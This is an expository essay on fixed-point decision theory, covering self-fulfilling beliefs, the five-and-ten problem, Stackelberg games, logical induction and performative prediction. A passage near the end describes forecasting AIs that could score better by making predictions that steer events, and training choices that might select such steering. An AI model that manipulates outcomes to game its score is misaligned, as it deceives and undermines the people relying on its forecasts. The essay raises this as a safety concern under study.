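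The agent then needs no list of available actions. Its actions are whatever parts of the world respond to its credences. Typing a word and ordering troops to a new position are therefore the same kind of thing, since both the fingers and the troops go where the agent expects them to. The placebo patient's recovery also counts as an action, although nobody would normally call it one. The disadvantage is that the agent must find out which parts of the world respond to its credences, a problem the next section discusses.

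This also bears on whether people may ignore their track record when predicting their own actions. Suppose a robot's motor has come on 10% of the time. The robot gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that the motor copies its credence and 0.1 to the hypothesis that the motor will keep coming on 10% of the time regardless. Then b(p) = 0.9p + 0.01, and the only fixed point is 0.1, so a small doubt has removed all of the robot's apparent control. If the main hypothesis is instead that the motor turns on above a threshold of 1/2, there are two fixed points, 0.01 and 0.91, and the robot can still choose the higher one. So a FixDT agent can't simply ignore its record, but how much the record constrains it depends on how it thinks the motor works.

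*Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026) applies the idea to people. On this view, to take an action, a person must think it is a good idea and also expect to act on good ideas. That would explain procrastination, and why a former alcoholic might put so much effort into maintaining an identity as a sober person.

### Agents that know what they will do

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the choice between the two notes to show what can go wrong when a formal agent knows its own behaviour. An agent normally evaluates an action by the probability of each outcome given that action. To calculate this for the $5 note, it divides the probability of taking the $5 and getting the outcome by the probability of taking the $5. If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, both numbers are zero and the answer is undefined.

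An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can do worse. Suppose it finds a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true. The second half is true because logic counts any "if" statement with a false first part as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. An agent of the kind Demski and Garrabrant describe will therefore find the proof and take the $5 if it searches for long enough.

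Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action avoids dividing by zero, but its estimates may still be absurd. It might think that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect turning right to be a disaster. Acting randomly now and then would give it real experience, but only of acting unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might benefit the applicant because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but an applicant who was the sort of person who steals wouldn't be hired.

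A FixDT agent avoids the division because it compares complete distributions. In one, it is certain to take the $10 and get $10, and in the other it is certain to take the $5 and get $5. Both are fixed points, and the agent can compare them before it is certain of either. But this works only if b is accurate about the option the agent rejects. If, according to b, taking the $10 yields nothing, the agent takes the $5, gets the $5 it expected and never discovers the mistake. *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* similarly objects that choosing the highest-utility fixed point brings back the five-and-ten problem, and that the agent would have to find every fixed point before doing anything.

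The essay's alternative is a gentle upward push on beliefs about goals. For example, a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race with training and a 4% chance without it. Evidence fixes these two figures, so a push on the runner's credence in winning barely changes them. It mainly raises the runner's credence that they will train, which is self-fulfilling and can rise almost to 1. The agent doesn't have to search through all the fixed points, but may get stuck at a poor one, as the essay acknowledges. On the placebo map, a small push would not move a patient from 0.146 to 0.854.

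*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to self-prediction, in which agents have beliefs about which "universe" they live in, and a universe includes the agent as well as its surroundings. One model therefore predicts both what the agent will observe and what it will do. The model must give every possible history and action a probability above zero, so that every "what if I did this?" question is well defined. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough to meet the requirement.

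In the basic version, these agents set aside their prediction of their own behaviour, work out which policy would have the best results and follow it. They don't act by believing that they will act. If their hypotheses include the true universe, their self-predictions come to match what they do because of their choices, whereas in FixDT choosing the prediction is choosing the action. Meulemans and colleagues still say that their agents act "as if" their actions decide which universe they live in, because each action rules out the universes in which the agent does something else.

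The grain of uncertainty doesn't ensure that an agent's beliefs about untried actions are right. Meulemans and colleagues describe this problem for conventional Bayesian agents, which might be so convinced that any change of behaviour would be catastrophic that they never try one. Their convergence theorem for self-predicting agents in general environments doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem guarantees only that each agent acts well according to its own beliefs and that experience doesn't contradict those beliefs.

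### Choosing beliefs in games

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Mennen claims that if one player always makes the best response, and the other knows this and picks the best fixed point, they will reach the Nash equilibrium that is best for the player who picks.

This is right for the stag hunt, in which two hunters, Ann and Ben, each choose between a stag and a hare. With invented payoffs, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Both hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. Suppose Ann acts as she believes she will, while Ben can read her beliefs and makes his best response. He hunts the stag if her credence that she will hunt it is above 3/4. Ann gets 4 if she is certain of hunting the stag, 3 if she is certain of hunting a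 hare, and less than 4 for any credence in between, so the rule picks the better equilibrium, in which both hunt the stag.

The next game is a test that is not in Mennen's post. Ann chooses U or D, Ben chooses L or R, and each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben plays L | Ben plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Ann plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann gets one more by playing U than by playing D. Ben's best response to U is L, so the only Nash equilibrium is (U, L), which gives Ann 2. But suppose Ann believes that she will play D. Ben sees this and plays R. Ann then plays D, so her belief was accurate, and she gets 3, which is more than she gets in the equilibrium. This result is not a Nash equilibrium, because Ann could have got 4 by switching to U.

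Ann can do even better by being unsure. If her credence in D is q, Ben plays R whenever q is above 1/2, which gives her an expected payoff of 4(1 − q) + 3q, or 4 − q. At q = 0.51 this is 3.49. This supports another of Mennen's claims, that the rule helps explain why players randomise. In ordinary decision theory, a mixture can't beat the best action in it, but this one does because Ben responds to the mixture itself.

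This is a game of commitment, or Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the same game, with each of the leader's payoffs lower by one, to show the value of commitment. Conitzer also notes that announcing D without committing to it would fail. The leader would still gain by playing U, so the follower would expect U and play L.

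Whether Mennen's claim is true depends on whether Ann's belief is more like a commitment or an announcement. If her beliefs control her actions, believing that she will play D commits her to it. The rule then picks the best commitment, and the claim is false in this game. If she can still compare payoffs before she moves, believing that she will play D would lead her to expect R and play U, making the belief false. Only beliefs that belong to a Nash equilibrium are then accurate, and the claim is true. But Mennen's account of action requires Ann to act as she believes she will, and in this case she no longer does. The two readings agree in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the best mixed commitments there are also Nash strategies.

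The commitment reading has a problem of its own at exactly q = 1/2, where Ben is indifferent. Ann gets 3.5 if he plays R but only 1.5 if he plays L. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that, for almost all payoffs, if the leader's best commitment involves randomising, the follower has another response that is just as good for the follower but worse for the leader. Unless Ben breaks the tie in Ann's favour, she has no best fixed point, because 0.501 is better than 0.51, 0.5001 is better still, and so on.

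If both players pick the best fixed point, Mennen says it is unclear what happens, because we would need to know what one player would do if the other changed strategy. This matters in the prisoner's dilemma. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who treats the other's strategy as given should defect. But if each player believes that the other's probability of cooperating is tied to their own, both can choose a fixed point where they cooperate. Agents in Meulemans and colleagues' framework can reason this way about exact copies of themselves, because choosing to cooperate is evidence that the copy will too. Demski points out that FixDT also allows this but is not impressed, because Demski knew of no theory showing that agents would learn to cooperate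 this way. Meulemans and colleagues have since proved that their agents' behaviour settles into a kind of equilibrium that can include cooperation, but they have not proved that it must include cooperation.

Mennen still expects two such players to reach at least a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, meaning one where neither player could gain without the other losing. In the prisoner's dilemma, this can be true only if we compare equilibria just with each other, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In other games, each player may favour a different equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's favourite and nothing if they go separately. If each believes in the equilibrium they like best, they go to different concerts.

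In a comment on Mennen's post, Stuart Armstrong notes that the result depends on whether the friends share a source of randomness. If both see the same coin toss, they can let it choose the concert, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. If they can only randomise separately, the equilibrium that treats them alike gives each an expected payoff of 2/3, because they often end up at different concerts. But a shared coin helps only if both friends expect to follow it, and each would rather follow one weighted towards their own favourite.

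## Can an agent learn which of its beliefs come true?

A FixDT agent's choice of credence is only as good as its belief function b. A designer could write into b that a robot's motor follows the robot's credences, but that would be much like giving the robot a list of actions, which FixDT was supposed to make unnecessary. In *FixDT*, Demski wants the robot to learn for itself what it controls, but is pessimistic about whether it can.

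The agent sees only outcomes, not the chances that its credences produce. If it could hold any credence and observe the resulting chance, it would only have to fit a curve to the points. Suppose the placebo patient has a recurring ailment and holds a credence of 0.7 every time. The chance of a cure is then about 0.727, and the patient would need roughly a thousand treatments to distinguish that from 0.7 with much confidence. FixDT may not even allow the patient to hold 0.7, since the agent can test the curve only at credences it already believes are fixed points.

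### How a logical inductor sets its prices

Demski pictures the learning process as something like logical induction, a theory of reasoning with limited computing power. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's credences as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents is a credence of 0.7. Computer programs trade at these prices, and the reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

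Building one is difficult because the prices and the trades depend on each other. Each day, the algorithm first merges the traders into one large trader. It admits one more trader each day from a list of all the efficient traders, gives each a budget to limit its losses, and gives less weight to those further down the list. The large trader's demand for each sentence may depend on that day's prices, but it must vary continuously with them.

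The algorithm then has to find prices at which the large trader can't profit. To prove that such prices exist, we can define an adjustment that adds to each price the number of shares the large trader would buy at current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at $0 and $1. This adjustment is a continuous map from the set of possible prices into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the large trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, and neither trade can make money, whatever turns out to be true. The computer approximates these prices by searching through lists of rational prices and taking the first one that limits the large trader's possible gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars. These gains never add up to more than a dollar, so the large trader can't exploit the market, and neither can any of the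 traders that make it up.

Continuity also handles paradoxical sentences. Consider a sentence with a new version for each day, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences converge to 80 cents. If the price were noticeably lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were noticeably higher, they would sell. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below. This resembles Mennen's small random error, except that here the uncertainty comes from the traders' limited precision and doesn't have to be added.

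That theorem covers self-defeating sentences, which leave the reasoner only one sensible price. The reverse case is a sentence that is true if its price is at least 80 cents and false otherwise. A market price near $1 makes it true and a price near $0 makes it false, so no trader can profit by betting against either price. The logical induction criterion allows both without favoring one. The algorithm takes the first prices that pass its test, and its search order is unrelated to what anyone wants. FixDT would have to add a step that chooses among fixed points by expected utility.

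### A false model that never gets caught

In Demski's version of learning, b is a weighted mixture of models, and the weights resemble traders' wealth. A model gains weight when it moves the credence towards the actual outcome. For example, if the agent's credence is 1/2 and one model would lower it to 1/3, that model gains weight if the event does not occur.

Demski assumes the easiest case for learning, in which one of the models is the true response map. Suppose that map has a good fixed point and a bad one, and the only other model moves every credence halfway to the bad fixed point. If the agent gives the false model enough weight, the mixture of the two models has no fixed point near the good one, so the agent settles on the bad one. Both models make the same prediction at that point, so nothing the agent observes there can be evidence against the false model.

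On the placebo map, we can calculate how much weight is enough. The false model sends a credence p to (p + 0.146)/2. If it has weight w, the mixture is

b(p) = (1 − w)f(p) + w(p + 0.146)/2.

The gloomy credence of 0.146 is a fixed point whatever w is. Any other fixed point must satisfy

1.6(1 − w)(p − 0.5)(0.854 − p) = w/2.

The product of the two brackets is largest halfway between 0.5 and 0.854, where it equals 1/32. The equation therefore has a solution only if 0.05(1 − w) is at least w/2, that is, if w is at most 1/11. As the false model's weight rises from zero, the hopeful fixed point falls from 0.854 to 0.677 and then vanishes. An agent that gives the true model 90% of the weight is already stuck at 0.146.

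If the false model's weight is below 1/11, the agent can learn, but it needs some luck. Suppose the weight starts at 5%. The hopeful fixed point is then about 0.80, where the true model predicts a cure 82% of the time and the false model 47%. On average the evidence favours the true model, and the credence should climb towards 0.854. But if the first treatment fails, which has an 18% chance, updating by Bayes's theorem raises the false model's weight to 13%. The hopeful fixed point then disappears, and the agent's credence falls to 0.146 and stays there whatever the results of later treatments.

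Demski compares this to a known problem with futarchy, a proposal to make decisions using prediction markets. Traders who bet enough money that an option would be a disaster can stop anyone from choosing it. They then get their money back, since nobody finds out whether they were right. Demski thinks Caspar Oesterheld's work on decision markets may be the best remedy, but has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

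### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. If we start near a fixed point and apply the response map repeatedly, the credence may move towards it or away from it, depending on the map's slope there. A slope between −1 and 1 shrinks small errors, so the fixed point attracts nearby credences. A slope above 1 or below −1 enlarges small errors, so the fixed point repels them. The slope of the placebo map at p is 4.8p(1 − p).

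| Fixed point | Slope | Type | A nearby credence and the chance it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.146 | 0.6 | Attracting | 0.20 gives 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | Repelling | 0.55 gives 0.560 |
| 0.854 | 0.6 | Attracting | 0.80 gives 0.817 |

Demski argues that an agent can learn only the attracting fixed points. If the patient's credence is 0.80, cures happen about 82% of the time, so a model that pushes the credence up towards 0.854 gains weight on average. If the credence is 0.55, cures happen 56% of the time, so a model that pulls it down towards 0.5 loses weight, even though 0.5 is also a fixed point. This is bad news if the attracting fixed points are terrible and the repelling ones wonderful, which is possible.

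Attraction isn't enough to guarantee that an agent finds a point, either. The hopeful point at 0.854 is attracting, but an agent with too much weight on the false model never finds it, because only an agent whose credence is already nearby sees the evidence for it.

Demski presents all this as a sketch of reasons for pessimism, "not a formal impossibility proof", and asks readers to say so if they can get FixDT to work.

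### The replies

A review beneath *FixDT* takes up that invitation. An agent watches two systems, A and B, each of which can be in one of two positions. It can control one of them and the other is a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which, so it gives each possibility a weight of 1/2. The controllable system responds to the agent's credence x that it will be in a given position, which it then takes with probability

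1/2 + 1/2 · ∛(2x − 1).

This response has attracting fixed points at 0 and 1 and a repelling one at 1/2.

At first the agent's doubt weakens its control without removing it. The mixture has fixed points for system A at about 0.32, 0.5 and 0.68. Suppose the agent prefers the position in question and holds 0.68. A then takes that position 85% of the time if it is the controllable system and half the time if it is the coin. The agent soon learns from the record which it is and shifts its weights, and its credence moves close to 1 for the system it controls. The reviewer notes that this fails if the extremes repel. With a cube in place of the cube root, the mixture's only fixed point is 1/2, where the agent can't learn which system it controls because both hypotheses predict coin tosses.

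This is a sketch of one case, but it shows that an agent can sometimes learn what it controls. It doesn't refute Demski's example. The reviewer's agent can learn because the two hypotheses make different predictions at the credence it prefers to hold. In Demski's example, the false model removes the only credence at which the agent could discover the error. Whether a FixDT agent learns therefore depends heavily on which wrong models it starts with and how much weight it gives them.

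Another reader doubted that the problem is peculiar to FixDT. The reader argued that if doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between your toes created utopia, you would never find that out either, and nobody would blame decision theory. Demski largely accepted the comparison, and said that the problem counts against FixDT only in the sense that we would be happier if the difficulty didn't exist. That seems a little generous to FixDT, because a robot that never learns to use its own motor has failed at an ordinary task, whereas we have no reason to expect the handstand to do anything.

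The same reader suggested that an agent could find repelling fixed points by exploring. If credences all around a region move outwards, there must be a fixed point inside, and the agent can narrow down where it is. Demski replied that an agent can't use exploration to confirm a fixed point it didn't already believe in, unless it breaks the rule against holding credences it thinks are inaccurate. The reader answered that results elsewhere on the curve can change what the agent believes about that point.

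They also disagreed about whether a trader could make a living by keeping the market at a repelling fixed point. Demski thought such a trader would eventually go broke. At the exact point, the price equals the true chance, so the trader's bets only break even on average, and a run of bad luck eventually uses up the money. The trader does worse by missing the point slightly. On the placebo map, a trader who tries to hold the price at 0.5 but gets it only to 0.49 pays 0.49 for shares worth 0.488. Near the attracting point at 0.854, a rough guess is profitable, because a trader who buys at 0.84 gets shares worth 0.845.

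The reader objected that once the agent holds an accurate credence, any model in which that credence is not a fixed point must predict something else, and will lose weight for it. This is true, since at a credence of 0.854 Demski's false model predicts a cure half the time and would soon be discredited. But the agent has to reach that credence first, and some trader has to pay to keep it there. The exchange ended without agreement, and neither side offered a proof.

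### Making the good beliefs attract

The reviewer saw nothing wrong with settling for attracting fixed points. Demski worries that these may be the bad ones and turns to active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which an organism moves by predicting its own movements. FixDT already shares that idea. Active inference adds that the predictions are biased towards success, and Demski considers two places to introduce that bias.

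One option is to change the machinery that carries out the action. A motor that copies the agent's credence makes every credence a fixed point, but none attracts because the slope is 1 everywhere. A "friendly actuator" would shift the credence towards the better outcome before copying it. For the choice between a $5 note and a $10 note, a robot arm might take the $10 with probability 0.2 + 0.8p, where p is the robot's credence that it will. The only fixed point is then certainty of taking the $10, and it attracts. Demski doesn't mind losing the other fixed points, since the robot has no use for them. The objection is that the arm now needs information about which outcome is better. With that information, it might as well pick the best action itself, which brings back ordinary decision theory with the decision moved into the arm.

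The other place is the belief itself. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs and knows that its forecasts affect them. It follows the best-fixed-point rule, aiming for as few runs as possible. But each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. Honest reporters raise the next forecast to match, which causes more runs, so the numbers keep climbing. The executives therefore ask for forecasts 10% below the honest figure. If the honest figure is 100, the network publishes 90, about 94 or 95 runs follow, and the numbers start to fall.

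Demski has two objections. First, the published figures are no longer anyone's honest estimate, so it is unclear why they should count as probabilities or why we should expect them to have the properties that make probabilities useful. Second, viewers who notice the discount can undo it, and then they react to 100 as before and the climb resumes. Whether the trick works therefore depends on whether whatever responds to the belief corrects for the bias. An audience might, but a body that responds to a feeling of confidence may not.

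### Forecasters that arrive without choosing

An agent that wants an accurate credence, but doesn't mind which one, has a much easier task. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study forecasting AIs whose predictions influence events. As explained earlier, such a forecaster can get a better score by being inaccurate if it takes its influence into account. A stop-gradient keeps it from doing so during training by treating the chance of the event as a constant when calculating how to improve the forecast, even though the forecast affects that chance.

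With the quadratic score, each training step moves the forecast p by a small multiple of f(p) − p, so the forecast stops only at a fixed point, where f(p) = p. Treutlein and Hudson show that a forecast that starts near a fixed point converges to it if the slope of f there is below 1 and the steps are small enough. Even a steep negative slope doesn't prevent this, because small steps don't overshoot. The trainer doesn't need to know f, since a step based on a single observed outcome is correct on average.

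On the placebo map, a forecast that starts below 0.5 ends at 0.146 and one that starts above 0.5 ends at 0.854, apart from the effects of chance. The patient's wishes don't affect where the forecast ends. Treutlein and Hudson count that as a safety advantage, because an AI that picked the fixed point might pick it for a bad reason. But they warn that an arbitrary fixed point may be harmful, and that the protection can fail if developers try many training methods and keep whichever gives the best total score, because they may then select a method that steers events.

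Companies face the same situation on a larger scale when they retrain models on data those models have influenced. In performative prediction, the field that studies this, a model is stable if retraining on the data it generates produces the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out the standard theorem, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the training loss curves, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. When the model predicts a single probability and the loss is squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the absolute slope of the response map stays below some constant less than 1.

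The placebo map fails this condition because its slope reaches 1.2 in the middle. Any map steep enough to have two fixed points also fails it, so the theorem guarantees convergence only when the agent has no choice to make because just one belief would make itself true.

When that condition fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses the map from the first section that jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, except that exactly 1/2 now gives 1. Retraining on the latest data then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps occur in practice. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff. Even when the response is continuous and a stable model must exist, finding one can be as hard as the hardest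 problems in PPAD, a class that includes computing Nash equilibria. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving every problem in this class.

Recent work avoids these obstacles by letting the forecaster randomise. Perdomo showed in 2025 that certain forecasting algorithms reach stability for yes-or-no outcomes if predictions affect only the outcomes. Farina and Perdomo extend this to any response to the predictions. They use no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that a model drawn at random from all those such an algorithm has produced is stable on average. In the jumping example, a forecaster that retrains on all its past data, not just the latest, predicts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 1/2 while the outcome keeps alternating. A logical inductor handles paradoxical sentences in a similar way. *Retraining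 Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports related stability results for language models.

The learner still has to try out a number of models on the world. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce that number from a power of 1/ε to roughly d log(1/ε), where ε is now the permitted error and d is the number of parameters. They also prove that, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the loss is well behaved and the response is weak enough, the average of the models in their mixture is a stable model. This reduction could matter a good deal for an agent that has to hold a belief to test it.

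But stability doesn't help an agent choose between fixed points. A patient who is gloomy (0.146) half the time and hopeful (0.854) the other half passes the test for a stable mixture. The patient's average penalty is 0.125, while the best single forecast for the same treatments, 0.5, would have had a penalty of 0.25.
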